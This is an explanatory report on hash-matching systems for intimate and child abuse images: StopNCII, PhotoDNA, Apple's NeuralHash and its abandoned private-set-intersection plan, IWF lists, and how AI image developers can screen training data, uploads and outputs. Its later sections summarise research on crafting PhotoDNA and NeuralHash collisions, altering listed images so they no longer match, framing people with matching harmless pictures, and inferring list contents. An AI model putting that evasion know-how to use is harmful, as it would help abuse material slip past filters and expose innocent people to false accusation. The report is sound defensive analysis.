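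### Matching without sending the hash

Hawkes and colleagues propose replacing the shared bank with private set intersection (PSI) between the victim's hashes and the hashes of everything on the platform. If nobody had posted the victim's picture, the platform would learn nothing about it.

Ordinary PSI protocols require too much computation or data transfer to compare a victim's handful of hashes with the billions of pictures and videos Instagram stores. Researchers had designed faster protocols for cases where one list is much shorter than the other, and separate protocols that let a third party, such as NCMEC, do much of the work. Hawkes and colleagues knew of none that combined both features, and planned to develop one. NCMEC's June 2026 handout still describes sharing the hash itself with platforms.

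Even a fast PSI protocol, in its usual form, would find only identical entries, but platforms also need to recognise pictures whose hashes are close. Madden and colleagues' results suggest that exact matching would miss many resized copies.

The other problem is that a blackmailer may post the picture months after the victim has closed the web page, so somebody has to keep the hash, or something computed from it, until then. PSI could hide the hashes from the 15 or so companies that now receive them, but NCMEC or another body would still have to hold a list. It might be possible to encrypt that list or split it between several organisations so that no single one could read it.

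### Would a hash bank help an AI image generator?

SWGfL's list of partners includes no AI image generator. Three of the partners, Meta, Microsoft and X, also offer AI tools that create images, but StopNCII.org describes its partners as checking what users upload, not what an AI system generates.

Checking an AI system's output against the bank would probably catch little. A perceptual hash matches copies of a particular photograph, but an image generator normally produces a new image each time. A fake nude of someone whose real pictures were in the bank would have a different hash. The check would work only if the generator closely reproduced a listed picture, for example one memorised from its training data.

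Checking the pictures that users upload for editing would help in some cases, such as when someone tries to alter a listed photograph. But people who make fake nudes often start from an ordinary clothed photograph, and StopNCII.org accepts only intimate images. A victim who has a copy of the fake can submit it, but by then the bank can only stop it from spreading.

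## Hash lists of child abuse images and AI image generators

StopNCII.org never needs to see a picture, because it relies on the person who submits the hash to say what the picture shows. A list of child abuse images could not work that way, since someone has to look at each image and confirm that it is illegal, and the law allows very few people to do so.

In Britain, making, possessing or distributing a child abuse image is a crime even if an AI system generated it, according to the UK Government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* factsheet (2026). The defences are narrow. *Exception for criminal proceedings, investigations etc*, a section of the Protection of Children Act 1978, protects people who can prove that they had to make an image to prevent, detect or investigate crime, or for criminal proceedings, and gives the security services a similar defence. Possession is also a crime in the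 United States, where federal law lets NCMEC, the charity behind Take It Down, give online services hashes of known abuse images but not the images themselves.

A developer that compiled its own list would therefore probably break the law. Instead, a few authorised bodies keep the images and share the hashes. They include NCMEC and the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds abuse images online and has them removed. The slides for Preneel's *The Ongoing Crypto Wars* (2026) likewise explain that perceptual hashes are used because nobody can give the images themselves to every service provider. According to the slides, one current database has more than 131 million entries.

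Hashing keeps the images away from developers, but the images are still stored elsewhere. Britain's Child Abuse Image Database alone holds millions of unique files from police investigations. Border officers can scan a traveller's phone for these files in about 15 seconds and get an alert if there is a match, without seeing the picture. The scan detects only images that are already in the database.

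### How PhotoDNA compares two pictures

NCMEC and hundreds of technology companies look for known abuse images with PhotoDNA, which Microsoft and the computer scientist Hany Farid developed in 2009. Microsoft has never published the full algorithm. Steinebach (2024), in *Robustness and Collision-Resistance of PhotoDNA*, pieced together its main steps from what its creators have disclosed:

1. The software turns the picture grey and shrinks it to 26 by 26 pixels.
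2. It divides the small picture into 36 overlapping squares.
3. In each square, it measures how sharply the brightness rises and falls, horizontally and vertically. This gives four numbers between 0 and 255.
4. The 36 squares together give 144 numbers, which make up the hash. At eight bits each, they take up 1,152 bits.

To compare two pictures, the software usually takes the difference between each pair of corresponding numbers, squares the differences, adds them up and takes the square root. If *x* and *y* are the two hashes, then:

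distance = √((*x*₁ − *y*₁)² + (*x*₂ − *y*₂)² + … + (*x*₁₄₄ − *y*₁₄₄)²)

If each of the 144 numbers in one hash differed by 12.5 from its counterpart in the other, the distance would be 150 (12.5 times the square root of 144). A threshold of 150 therefore allows a typical difference of about 5% of the scale. Microsoft has not disclosed which threshold it uses, but researchers have recommended values between 150 and 175.

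### Training data, uploads and outputs

Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, joined the IWF in July 2024 and gained access to its hash list. Technology companies can use the list to stop people from uploading, downloading, viewing, sharing or hosting known abuse images (IWF, 2024). More than 200 companies were using the charity's services at the time.

An AI developer can apply such a list to the training data, to the pictures that users upload, and to the pictures that the model generates. It is probably most useful for training data, because most of those pictures are already on the internet and someone may have catalogued them.

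The best-known example is LAION-5B, a public index of links to more than five billion pictures, which developers used to train image generators including early versions of Stable Diffusion. In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that the index contained links to more than a thousand confirmed abuse images. LAION, the German non-profit that compiled the index, withdrew it and published a new version in August 2024 with 2,236 suspect links removed. It found these links by comparing the index with lists from the IWF and other child protection organisations, so its staff did not have to open the pictures. Removing the links did not change models already trained on the old version.

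Hash lists also work reasonably well on uploads. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have described comparing users' uploads with hashes of known abuse images. This can stop someone from giving an image generator one of those images to alter.

Checking the pictures a model generates against the list achieves much less, because a generator normally produces a new picture. StopNCII.org's bank has the same limitation.

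Like any filter, this one leaks information about its list, since a user may infer from a refused upload that the picture is on it. But testing this filter is much riskier than testing ChatGPT's blocked names. American law requires online services to report apparent child abuse images to NCMEC, which passes reports to the police, so an offender who uploads a picture to test the filter may be giving the police evidence.

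### What a list can do about new images

Realistic AI-generated abuse images go on the IWF's hash list once somebody has found them. According to the IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*, British law treats them like photographs if nobody can tell the difference. The IWF puts cartoons and other non-photographic images on a separate list.

In 2025 the IWF recorded 449,298 abuse images, of which 4,586, or about 1%, were AI-generated. In October it reported finding more AI-generated images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. Adding their hashes to the list stops people from sharing the same images again, but doesn't stop anyone from generating new ones, which have different hashes.

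The list fails even when the police already know the child. The IWF often sees new AI-generated images of well-known victims, because offenders train models on photographs of them. According to the UK Government, the IWF found one web page with links to models that imitated 128 named victims. The old photographs of these children may all be on the hash list, but a perceptual hash records the composition of one photograph rather than the identity of the person in it.

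To recognise new images, a developer needs a classifier, a model trained to judge what a picture shows. Steinebach also concludes that unknown abuse images require one. Classifiers are usually trained on many examples, which the developer cannot legally collect, so an organisation with authorised access to the images has to do the training. Thorn, an American child protection charity, has trained a classifier partly on material reported to NCMEC and offers it to technology companies. OpenAI has said that it runs this classifier on uploads, alongside hash matching.

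With this arrangement, the developer holds neither the images nor their hashes, only a trained model or access to one. The model may still retain traces of individual examples, as language models do. But the developer loses the human review behind a hash list, because a classifier's output on a new picture is a prediction that nobody has checked. When a picture matches a hash, a trained analyst has already looked at the original and decided that it was illegal, so the only doubt is whether the two pictures are the same.

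In Internet Policy Review's *Chat control proposes one law for two problems*, Vera Wilde, a researcher at the Charité hospital in Berlin, criticizes a proposed EU regulation that opponents call "Chat Control". She argues that the law should treat the two kinds of detection separately, and she wants a credible plan for validating classifiers before anyone uses them to look for new material. By 1 December 2026, 594 researchers had signed a letter asking the EU to reject proposals that they say could allow indiscriminate scanning of private messages. They argue that the detection technology cannot give reliable results, according to The Brussels Times' *Nearly 600 researchers urge EU to reject 'Chat Control' proposal* (2026).

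Martin (2026), in *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules*, reports that the British regulator Ofcom will require large platforms to look for abuse images that nobody has seen or hashed before. The rules take effect in February 2027 if Parliament approves them. They cover only content that users share publicly, so they would probably not apply to a picture that an image generator shows only to the person who requested it.

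### Testing a model without committing a crime

A developer also needs to know whether its safeguards work. The direct test is to ask the model for an abuse image, but if the safeguards fail, the tester has made one. The UK Government's *Crime and Policing Bill Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum* (November 2025) acknowledges that companies are "legally blocked, or face significant legal risk" if they run such tests. As a result, it says, they cannot identify when their safeguards fail or verify that a change has helped.

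The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lets the government create a legal defence for people it has authorised to test whether a technology can produce prohibited material. The government can attach conditions to each authorisation, make it an offence to break them, and charge fees. The defence can also cover tests for extreme pornography and for intimate images made without consent.

This power took effect on 29 June 2026, but nobody can rely on the defence until the government has made detailed regulations and Parliament has approved them. The Act also makes it an offence to make, possess or supply an AI tool made or adapted to generate child abuse images. The maximum sentence is five years, but this part of the Act was not yet in force in August 2026.

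Technology companies and child safety charities could become authorised testers, according to the BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing*. The IWF welcomed the plan but pointed out that the law does not require companies to test their models before release.

Authorised testing can itself create a small amount of sensitive data. Each time a safeguard fails, the tester may be left with an illegal image and a record of the request that produced it, which would be useful to an offender. The government seems aware of this risk. PublicTechnology's *New laws aim to tackle AI generated child abuse material* (2025) describes plans for a group of experts to work on protecting sensitive data, preventing leaks of illegal content and supporting the researchers who have to see it.

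### Accidental matches between faces

For known images, the main technical question is how often the hashes are wrong. In their study of PhotoDNA, published at USENIX Security in 2026, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel also tested NeuralHash, the function Apple built for its abandoned plan to check users' photographs. They looked for natural collisions, which are matches between different, ordinary pictures that nobody has altered to produce a match.

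They hashed the 202,599 celebrity portraits described earlier and the same number of pictures without people. They counted only identical hashes as matches for NeuralHash, which produces 96-bit hashes, but for PhotoDNA they counted hashes within a distance of 150 or 175. The pictures without people produced no false matches with either function, but the portraits did.

| Function | False matches | Comparisons per false match | Portraits wrongly matched by a million-entry list | Near copies missed |
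|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralHash, exact match | 12 | 1.7 billion | 1 in 1,700 | 64.7% |
| PhotoDNA, threshold 150 | 1 | 20.5 billion | 1 in 20,500 | 24.1% |
| PhotoDNA, threshold 175 | 32 | 640 million | 1 in 640 | 17.8% |

As in the earlier PhotoDNA calculation, the third column is the portraits' 20.5 billion pairs divided by the number of false matches, and the fourth is the third divided by a million.

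If the 96 bits of a NeuralHash were independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1, the first collision would normally appear after about 280 trillion pictures. Among the portraits, it appeared after about 70,000. Portraits resemble one another, so some bits lean towards one value. Thirty of the 96 bits were 1 less than 35% or more than 65% of the time, though only two were below 20% or above 80%. For the pictures without people, every bit was 1 between 35% and 65% of the time. Many bits also tended to change together when the pictures showed faces.

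When Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel heavily blurred the portraits, false NeuralHash matches rose from 12 to 270. They tested blurring because people who share abuse images often blur faces to hide the perpetrators.

The researchers measured how well each hash distinguishes images by calculating the length of an ideal hash that would collide equally often. Apple's 96-bit NeuralHash performed like an ideal hash of about 31 bits. PhotoDNA's hash is 12 times as long, at 1,152 bits, but performed like an ideal hash of 34 bits at the stricter threshold and 29 at the looser one.

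NeuralHash's reported miss rate of 64.7% (the paper's counts, 1,559 matches among 4,629 near copies, give 66.3%) would be lower in a system that also accepted close hashes, as Apple's documents describe, but such a system would produce more false matches. The figures may also exaggerate how often these functions fail to recognise a real copy, because the near copies include separate photographs with a very similar pose as well as edited versions of a single photograph. A filter for known images could reasonably let a different photograph through.

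This may help explain why Steinebach got much better results. He compressed and resized 2,000 photographs of cheerleaders in similar poses, and PhotoDNA recognised around 99% of the copies at thresholds between 150 and 175. Cropping made it much less accurate. He found no false matches at these thresholds, either among the cheerleaders or in a larger test that compared 600 pictures with a collection of 160,000.

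His results do not contradict those of Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel. The larger test involved only about 96 million comparisons, so at the rates in the table it would probably have produced no false matches even if every picture had been a portrait.

### One in 50 billion what?

In 2008, Microsoft, NCMEC and Farid agreed that PhotoDNA should wrongly flag no more than one in 50 billion images as child abuse. A 2023 European Commission report repeated the figure as an estimate "based on testing". Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel traced it to a 2019 report by Farid, which does not explain how he arrived at it. They conclude that the false positive rates of PhotoDNA and NeuralHash are many orders of magnitude higher.

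Much of the gap depends on what one counts. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel count the share of pictures in a collection that match at least one different picture in it. This share grows with the collection, because each picture has more chances to match. For PhotoDNA at the threshold of 150, they estimate a share of 0.005% in a collection of a million portraits and 0.51% in one of 100 million.

The rate per comparison does not grow in this way. At the threshold of 150, the experiment produced a single false match in 20.5 billion comparisons, a rate of the same order as one in 50 billion. If the true rate were one in 50 billion, an experiment of this size would produce at least one false match about a third of the time. The 95% confidence interval runs from about one in 4 billion to one in 800 billion, and even this interval assumes that the comparisons are independent, although each picture appears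 in more than 200,000 of them.

So the result at a threshold of 150 doesn't show that PhotoDNA misses its target per comparison. It doesn't show that portraits are worse than other pictures at that threshold either, because the difference between one false match and none is too small. The result at 175 is much stronger evidence, because a rate of one in 50 billion would imply an average of 0.4 false matches, and there were 32.

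However, the 2008 target refers to wrongly identified images, not comparisons. That is also what matters to users, because the software compares each picture with every entry on the list. Suppose all 131 million entries in the database that Preneel mentions were PhotoDNA hashes. At one false match in 20.5 billion comparisons, the software would wrongly match about one portrait in 160; at one in 50 billion, about one in 380. These figures are probably too high, because real lists mix several kinds of hash and most pictures are not portraits. But they show that even a very low error rate per comparison can cause many errors if the list is long.

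Apple told Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel that it had reproduced all their results, acknowledged the problems and was investigating solutions. A newer version of NeuralHash, which has been on Mac computers since early 2024, performed about as badly as the earlier one. Microsoft had what the researchers call constructive discussions with them about the weaknesses. The researchers confirm that their results apply to the version of PhotoDNA now in use and say that Microsoft continues to update it.

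No one yet knows whether the error rates would be similar for real abuse images. The researchers asked organisations with access to such images to help, but had received no positive response when they submitted the paper. The celebrity portraits are a narrow sample, as most are frontal and more than 70% show white people. Abuse images may be more varied, in which case false matches would be rarer. The law that keeps the images away from developers also makes it hard for outsiders to check the detection tools.

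### Collisions made on purpose

Accidental error rates are a poor guide to how often someone could fool the system on purpose. *White-Box Attacks on PhotoDNA Perceptual Hash Function* (Deryck, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, March 2026) gives the first mathematical description of a function whose outputs match PhotoDNA's on a large database of test images. The paper's attacks ran on an ordinary laptop in seconds or minutes and nearly always succeeded.

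They could produce different pictures with exactly the same hash, including one whose hash matched that of a chosen picture. They could also change a picture so that it looked the same but no longer matched. Earlier attacks had taken hours on many computers and produced only close matches.

The first result means that someone could incriminate an innocent person by sending them a harmless picture whose hash matches that of an abuse image. An AI developer that suspended accounts automatically after a match could wrongly suspend that person, but a reviewer who looked at the picture would see the mistake. The second result is harder to defend against, because reviewers don't see pictures that the filter lets through.

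Deryck and colleagues also recovered the rough shapes in a picture from its PhotoDNA hash. Neural networks had already produced blurred likenesses from these hashes, but they filled in much of the detail from their training data. Deryck and colleagues believe their result disproves the claim that PhotoDNA is irreversible.

A leaked hash list would do some harm to the children in the images, even though it would not release the images. A thief would also learn which pictures the authorities know about, at least among those the thief already had. The risk increases with the number of companies that hold a copy. It would be greater still if client-side scanning, in which software checks pictures on the user's own phone or computer, required every device to store the list.

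Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel suggest that a longer, better-designed hash might produce fewer accidental collisions, but it would necessarily carry more information about the picture.

### The case for keeping it, with human review

Despite these findings, companies have good reasons to keep using hash lists on their own servers. Steinebach calls PhotoDNA a "solid robust hash algorithm", though he thinks some public claims about it are exaggerated. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel don't expect companies to abandon it. They accept that the stricter threshold may be manageable with extensive human checks and a right of appeal, although they think the number of errors would still be significant. They object most strongly to client-side scanning, which they consider highly problematic even with a perfect hash, because governments could extend it to other material.

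Figures from a real service suggest what reviewers would face. In 2025, the IWF launched a matching service for smaller websites that uses PhotoDNA and other kinds of hash. IWF's *Image Intercept* reports that by the end of the year the service had compared 12,607,541 pictures and videos with the list and confirmed 16,339 matches, or about one in 770 files.

If all 12.6 million files had been portraits and the list had contained a million PhotoDNA hashes, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel's rate implies about 600 false matches at a threshold of 150, so reviewers would have rejected roughly one match in 28. At 175, it implies nearly 20,000 false matches, more than the number of real ones. Human review therefore looks practical at the stricter threshold of 150, even on pessimistic assumptions, but that threshold also misses more copies.

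Meta reported a false positive rate of 0.12% after appeals in 2024. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel see this as consistent with their estimates. The comparison is uncertain, because a rate after appeals probably measures mistakes among the pictures Meta removed, not among all the pictures it checked.

Reviewing flagged images also creates problems. Companies have to store wrongly flagged pictures until somebody has looked at them, and users may lose access to their accounts and personal data in the meantime. Correct matches can also lead to innocent people. In the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia, prosecutors declined to open about 2,300 investigations in 2024 after concluding that the people reported to them had done nothing wrong. According to Internet Policy Review, criminals had hijacked their social media accounts and used them to post abuse images, which the software then flagged.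 A prosecutor had to read each case before dropping it, and the office has 13 prosecutors for this work.

The harm from a false match also depends on what the developer does next. If an image generator withholds a picture because its hash is too close to a listed one, the user can ask for another, but if the developer reports a user for an upload, a mistake could lead to a police investigation.

Reporting can also leave a developer holding some abuse images, which the hash lists were meant to avoid. Since 2024, American law has required an online service that reports an abuse image to NCMEC to preserve the report's contents for a year. A developer that has never held the original collection may therefore build up a smaller one from its users' uploads, and has to protect it.

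## Apple's plan to match photos privately

Companies that compare uploads with lists of known abuse images normally do so on their own servers, where their software can read every picture. In August 2021, Apple announced a system designed to let it find such images in iCloud Photos accounts without learning anything about a user's other pictures. It planned to launch the system in the United States later that year, but never did.

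Apple's *Expanded Protections for Children* (2021) and a longer security review, Apple (2021), describe the process:

1. Child protection organisations compute a perceptual hash, called a NeuralHash, of each abuse image they hold. They send the hashes to Apple.
2. Apple keeps only the hashes that it has received from at least two organisations under different governments. It blinds each one with a secret key and puts the resulting table in its operating system, so that every device has the same copy.
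3. When a user uploads a photo to iCloud, the phone computes the photo's NeuralHash and uses it to look up entries in the table.
4. The phone uploads the photo with an encrypted "safety voucher", which contains the photo's NeuralHash and a low-resolution copy.
5. Apple's servers can remove a voucher's outer layer of encryption only if the photo matches the table. They can remove the inner layer only if the account has more than about 30 matching photos.
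6. Apple compares the low-resolution copies with the list again, using a different perceptual hash. If they still match, an employee looks at them. If they show child abuse, Apple disables the account and reports the user to NCMEC.

Steps 3 to 5 are a form of private set intersection (PSI). In a typical PSI protocol, the user gets the result and the software processes the user's whole list together, according to *A Concrete-Security Analysis of the Apple PSI Protocol* (Bellare, 2021). Apple wanted to receive the result itself and needed to process each photo separately as the user uploaded it.

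PSI finds only identical entries, so Apple needed NeuralHash to give near copies of a photo the same hash. The protocol in *The Apple PSI System* (Bhowmick, Boneh and colleagues, 2021) would miss a match if an edit changed a single bit of the hash. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, however, understood Apple's documents to mean that close hashes would also count as matches.

### How the outer layer opens

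The blinding works much like the OPRF in Google's password check, and the same small numbers can illustrate it. All calculations are modulo 23. Apple's secret key is 5, and a listed image's NeuralHash corresponds to the number 4. Apple raises 4 to the power 5 and puts the result, 12, in the table. It also raises a fixed public number, 2, to the power 5 and publishes the result, 9.

Suppose a user uploads a copy of the listed image.

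1. The phone converts the photo's NeuralHash to a number, again 4, and finds 12 in the corresponding place in the table.
2. It picks two random numbers, 3 and 2, and computes 4³ × 2², which leaves a remainder of 3. It sends the 3 to Apple.
3. It uses the same random numbers to compute 12³ × 9², which leaves a remainder of 13. It encrypts the voucher with 13 as the key, which it does not send.
4. Apple raises the 3 it received to the power of its secret key, 5. The result is 243, which leaves a remainder of 13, so Apple can open the outer layer.

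Apple and the phone get the same number because (4³ × 2²)⁵ equals (4⁵)³ × (2⁵)², where 4⁵ comes from the table and 2⁵ is the other published number.

Suppose the user uploads a different photo, whose number is 18, and the phone finds the same 12 in the table. With the same random numbers, the phone again encrypts the voucher with 13, but it sends Apple the remainder of 18³ × 2², which is 6. Apple raises 6 to the power 5 and gets a remainder of 2 instead of 13, so it cannot open the voucher.

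The phone performs the same steps in both cases, and it would need Apple's key to find out whether the 12 belonged to its photo. The real system uses points on an elliptic curve instead of these small numbers. Nobody knows a practical way to work out the key from the published values there, though the problem is well studied. The real table also has two possible places for each hash, so the phone repeats the calculation for both.

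Apple never tells the phone whether a photo matched. Bhowmick and colleagues explain that otherwise a user could add test pictures and use the results to work out what was on the list. Hiding the results prevents almost all of this leakage, since a user learns nothing unless Apple disables the account. An output filter can't hide its matches this way, because the user sees that it has withheld something.

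### A secret split into shares

A single match would open only the outer layer of a voucher. The inner layer is encrypted with a key that the user's devices create for the whole account, and each voucher carries one share of that key. This is threshold secret sharing, which splits a secret so that a chosen number of shares can recover it but fewer reveal nothing.

The simplest version uses a straight line. Suppose the secret is 7 and any two shares should reveal it. The phone picks a random slope, say 3, and draws the line *y* = 7 + 3*x*. Each share is a point on the line, such as (1, 10), (2, 13) or (3, 16). Someone with the first and third points can see that the line rises by 6 over a distance of 2, so its slope is 3. Its height at *x* = 0 is therefore 10 − 3 = 7, which is the secret. Someone with only the first point learns nothing about the secret, because a line through (1, 10) can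 have any height at *x* = 0.

To require three shares to recover the secret, the phone uses a parabola, since two points don't determine one. For a threshold of 30, it uses a curve that takes 31 points to determine. Real systems also calculate with remainders, which makes every possible secret equally likely to someone with too few shares. *A Review of the Cryptography Behind the Apple PSI System* (Pinkas, 2021), a cryptographer's review that Apple commissioned or at least published, notes that this part would withstand an attacker with unlimited computing power.

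Secret sharing alone would still let Apple count how many outer layers it could open for each account. To prevent this, each phone would occasionally replace a real voucher with a synthetic one that always opened but contained a random share. In an example from the cryptography blog Decentralized Thoughts, a user has 95 apparent matches, of which 25 are real and 70 synthetic. Apple could not tell them apart or recover the key. Once there were enough real shares, Apple could identify them because only they would fit the same curves.

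A user with the same photo on a phone and a tablet would upload two vouchers for it. Both would contain the same share, so the photo would count once. But if the user had copied the photo onto each device separately, it would count twice. Bhowmick and colleagues say Apple handled this with a mechanism outside the protocol, but they do not describe the mechanism.

### What Apple held

The cryptography hid the list from users, but Apple received it as ordinary NeuralHashes. Bellare states that Apple holds the set of fingerprints, while NCMEC or other organisations hold the images. The blog Educated Guesswork explains that Apple takes the hashes and blinds them with a key that only Apple knows.

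| Party | What it would have held | What the design hid from it |
|---|---|---|
| User | Own photos and the blinded table | The listed hashes, and whether any photo matched |
| Apple | The hash lists, the secret key and every voucher | The abuse images, photos that did not match, and the contents of matching vouchers below the threshold |
| Child protection organisations | The abuse images and their hashes | Users' photos, apart from any in a report |
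| Thief with a phone | The blinded table | The listed hashes |
| Thief with a phone and Apple's key | The table and the means to test guesses | Listed hashes that the thief could not guess |

Once Apple had built the table, its servers would need only the secret key to process vouchers, so in principle Apple could delete the readable hashes. But it would need them, or new copies from the organisations, each time it updated the list. It also promised auditors proof that it had built the table correctly. Checking the second perceptual hash would require a separate list, and Apple does not say who would store that list or in what form.

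Even without the readable hashes, Apple could test any picture by hashing it, blinding the hash with the key and looking for the result in the table. It could not try every possible NeuralHash, because there are about 8 × 10²⁸. Phone numbers are few enough that whoever held the key to a table of blinded numbers could easily try them all.

The table's safety also depends on the elliptic-curve problem staying hard. Decentralized Thoughts says that, with long enough encryption keys, the part of the system that protects users' photos would resist a quantum computer, but it makes no such claim about the list. Since every iPhone would have carried the table, anyone could have saved a copy and kept it until somebody found a way to break it.

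Apple was willing to hold the hashes and wanted to learn about matches without seeing users' photos, whereas an AI developer already sees its model's outputs and wants to check them without holding the list. If the developer used Apple's protocol, it would have the phone's role, and an outside body would have to take Apple's. Only that body would learn about matches, so the developer wouldn't know which outputs to block.

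Two other features suit Apple's purpose but not an output blocklist. The table could omit a small, random selection of listed hashes to save space, because Apple was looking for people with large collections. Apple also would not act on an account until it had more than 30 matches, which protects users from mistakes. If someone asks for a single phone number to be blocked, every copy of the table must include it, and the first match must trigger the block.

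### One account in a trillion

Apple set the threshold so that the chance of wrongly flagging any given account would be below one in a trillion. To test NeuralHash, it compared 100 million ordinary photographs with NCMEC's hashes and found three false matches. It found none among about 500,000 pornographic pictures of adults. To calculate the threshold, it assumed a much higher rate, one false match per million photos, and a photo library larger than any user's.

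Apple describes a false match rate of one in a million as two orders of magnitude above the measured rate, though it is only about 33 times higher. The threshold of 30 matches more than compensates for this smaller margin. If false matches are independent and occur once per million photos, someone would need roughly six million photos before the chance of passing 30 false matches reached one in a trillion.

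The assumption of independence is the weaker part of the estimate. People often take several pictures of the same scene, and a function designed to give near copies the same hash will tend to match all of them wrongly if it matches one wrongly. Ten versions of the same photo might then count as ten matches, unless Apple's mechanism for handling duplicates, which it did not describe, removed them. The error rate also depends on what people photograph. At the rate Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel later measured for portraits against a million-entry list, about 10,000 portraits would be enough to reach the one-in-a-trillion figure.

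That is still a small risk for any one person, and an employee would look at the pictures before Apple reported anyone. Pinkas points out that the cryptography would add almost no false matches, so any errors would come from NeuralHash.

### Collisions within weeks

The estimate covered only accidental matches. Within weeks of the announcement, researchers produced visibly different pictures with the same NeuralHash. Struppek and colleagues (2022) later showed that small changes to a picture could give it a chosen hash or stop it from matching the original. They also used hashes to guess what kind of thing a picture showed and were right up to 52% of the time in some categories, according to Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel.

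Researchers could study NeuralHash so quickly because Apple had put it on its devices, where anyone with enough skill could extract it. Apple abandoned the plan, but NeuralHash is still on its devices, and the company has not disclosed what the function does there now.

The most worrying possibility was that someone could send a victim harmless-looking pictures that matched the list. Apple had allowed for this in its security review. If an account passed the threshold, Apple would check the low-resolution copies with a second, independent perceptual hash. A picture altered to fool NeuralHash would probably not match under the second hash. Educated Guesswork describes this check as a way to reduce the chance that Apple's employees would see innocent people's photos. If the pictures did match again, an employee would still see that they were harmless.

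This was a good defence against false accusations. The attacker would also need to know the NeuralHash of at least one listed image, which the blinded table does not reveal, and to get more than 30 such pictures into the victim's iCloud account. But neither check would catch a listed image altered to avoid a match.

### Checking a list that nobody may see

Many critics were more concerned about what else the list might contain. The system would look for any hashes Apple put on the list, and a hash of a political cartoon looks no different from a hash of an abuse image. American law did not allow Apple to hold the original images, so the company could not check the entries itself. In its security review, Apple assumed that an organisation might send it the wrong hashes, by mistake or under pressure from a government.

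The rule that two organisations under different governments must submit each hash was meant to prevent this. It would stop most mistakes and any government acting alone, but not two governments working together. Employees provided another check, because Apple told them to report only child abuse. If someone had slipped political images onto the list, an employee would see that the matching pictures were not child abuse and report nobody. But by then Apple would have opened a user's private pictures, and the user's safety would depend on Apple's promise to refuse government requests to report other material.

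Apple also planned to publish a root hash, a short fingerprint of the whole table, for each version of its operating system. Users could compare it with the root hash on their own phones to confirm that Apple had not given them a different table from everyone else. Auditors could visit Apple and verify that it had built the table from the organisations' lists without adding or removing anything. The organisations would not have to show the auditors any hashes or images, so the auditors could establish where the entries came from but not what images they represented.

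The table also had more places than entries. Apple was supposed to fill the empty places with random values, which look the same as blinded hashes to anyone without the key, so a dishonest company could use those places for extra entries. Bhowmick and colleagues left this problem to measures outside the protocol. Decentralized Thoughts suggests that NCMEC could certify the hashes, and that Apple could then use a zero-knowledge proof, which proves a statement without revealing the data behind it, to show that the other places were empty.

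### Why Apple abandoned the plan

Apple paused the plan after the criticism and dropped it in December 2022. In August 2023, Sarah Gardner, who ran the child protection group Heat Initiative, wrote to Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, asking the company to honour its original intention. The reply from Erik Neuenschwander, Apple's director of user privacy and child safety, is the company's fullest explanation of why it dropped the plan.

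According to Apple (2023), it had consulted child safety advocates, human rights organisations, security experts and academics, and concluded that the system was "not practically possible to implement without ultimately imperiling" users' security and privacy. It gave three main reasons:

- Scanning everyone's stored data would create new ways for thieves to attack it.
- A system that looked for one kind of content could lead to demands to look for others, including political or religious material, and to search encrypted messages. If Apple built it for one government, others might want their own versions.
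- Scanning systems make mistakes. Apple referred to innocent parents who had got into trouble on other platforms over ordinary pictures of their babies.

The second reason is the strongest, and it is essentially the critics' argument from 2021. Apple answered them at the time with the rule about two organisations, the root hash and its promise to refuse. Now Apple itself asked how users could be sure that nobody had reconfigured such a tool to look for something else.

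The other two fit the 2021 design less well. Much of the letter is about scanning pictures in the cloud, which Apple had designed its system to avoid. Parents' new baby pictures wouldn't be on a list of known images, so the system would flag them only after many false matches. The risk of flagging them is greater with classifiers that look for new material.

Apple did not claim to have found a fault in the cryptography, and few critics had disputed the security proofs. The proofs showed that Apple would learn only about photos on the list, but they could not determine which photos should be on it.

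Apple instead expanded a feature that warns children about nude pictures they receive or try to send. The feature uses a classifier on the child's device and needs no list, and Apple does not see the pictures.

### Comparing hashes that are close

Apple relied on NeuralHash to give near copies of a photo the same hash. Other researchers have tried to measure the distance between two hashes without revealing either. One tool for this is homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers and get an encrypted answer.

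Kulshrestha and Mayer (2021) designed such a system for encrypted messaging. As Thomas and colleagues summarise it, the user's device counts the bits that differ between its picture's hash and a listed hash, without seeing the listed hash. The device fetches the encrypted entries with private information retrieval, which lets someone look up part of a database without the database's owner learning which part. The service learns nothing about the picture except whether it matches.

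This arrangement hides users' pictures from the service and the list from users. Like Apple's plan, it requires users to trust whoever chose the entries. It also has the weaknesses of perceptual hashes, since making the comparison private doesn't prevent someone from engineering a collision.

Some other designs are faster but split the work between two servers and assume that their operators will not share information. Thomas and colleagues consider this assumption unproven for encrypted messaging, because operators who did share information could see exactly what the user was checking. Thomas and colleagues also doubt designs that rely on secure hardware, because researchers have broken the protections of a leading type.

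### Letting the public check the list

Kulshrestha and Mayer returned to the question of trust with another colleague. Scheffler, Kulshrestha and Mayer (2023), in *Public Verification for Private Hash Matching*, start from systems like Apple's, in which users cannot see the list and the service cannot see pictures that don't match. They add three kinds of check:

1. Outside groups can certify that they approve the list, and users can verify the certificates.
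2. The service can prove that a particular lawful picture is not on the list.
3. Users eventually find out if the system has wrongly flagged one of their pictures.

The first check spreads the trust more widely, but users must still rely on groups that have seen the list or know what it contains. The third check gives users, after a delay, some of the feedback that Apple withheld. Scheffler and colleagues accept that technology alone cannot fully settle whether a list or the software that uses it deserves trust.

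The second check would work well for a famous news photograph that a government might want to suppress, but it would be dangerous for a list of private people's details. If a company could prove that one phone number was not on its blocklist, its failure to prove the same for another number would reveal that the second number was on it. The public would probably have to rely on the certificates for such a list.

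### Blocklists that users can challenge

In their 2023 paper on blocklists, Thomas and colleagues wanted to block harmful material on users' devices instead of reporting people. This is closer to an output filter's job. Their design separates several roles that Apple's plan partly combined:

- Curators, such as child protection or anti-phishing organisations, decide what belongs on the list and sign each entry.
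- An enforcer, typically the company that provides the service, holds the list and answers queries from users' devices.
- Auditors check that the list and the answers are correct.

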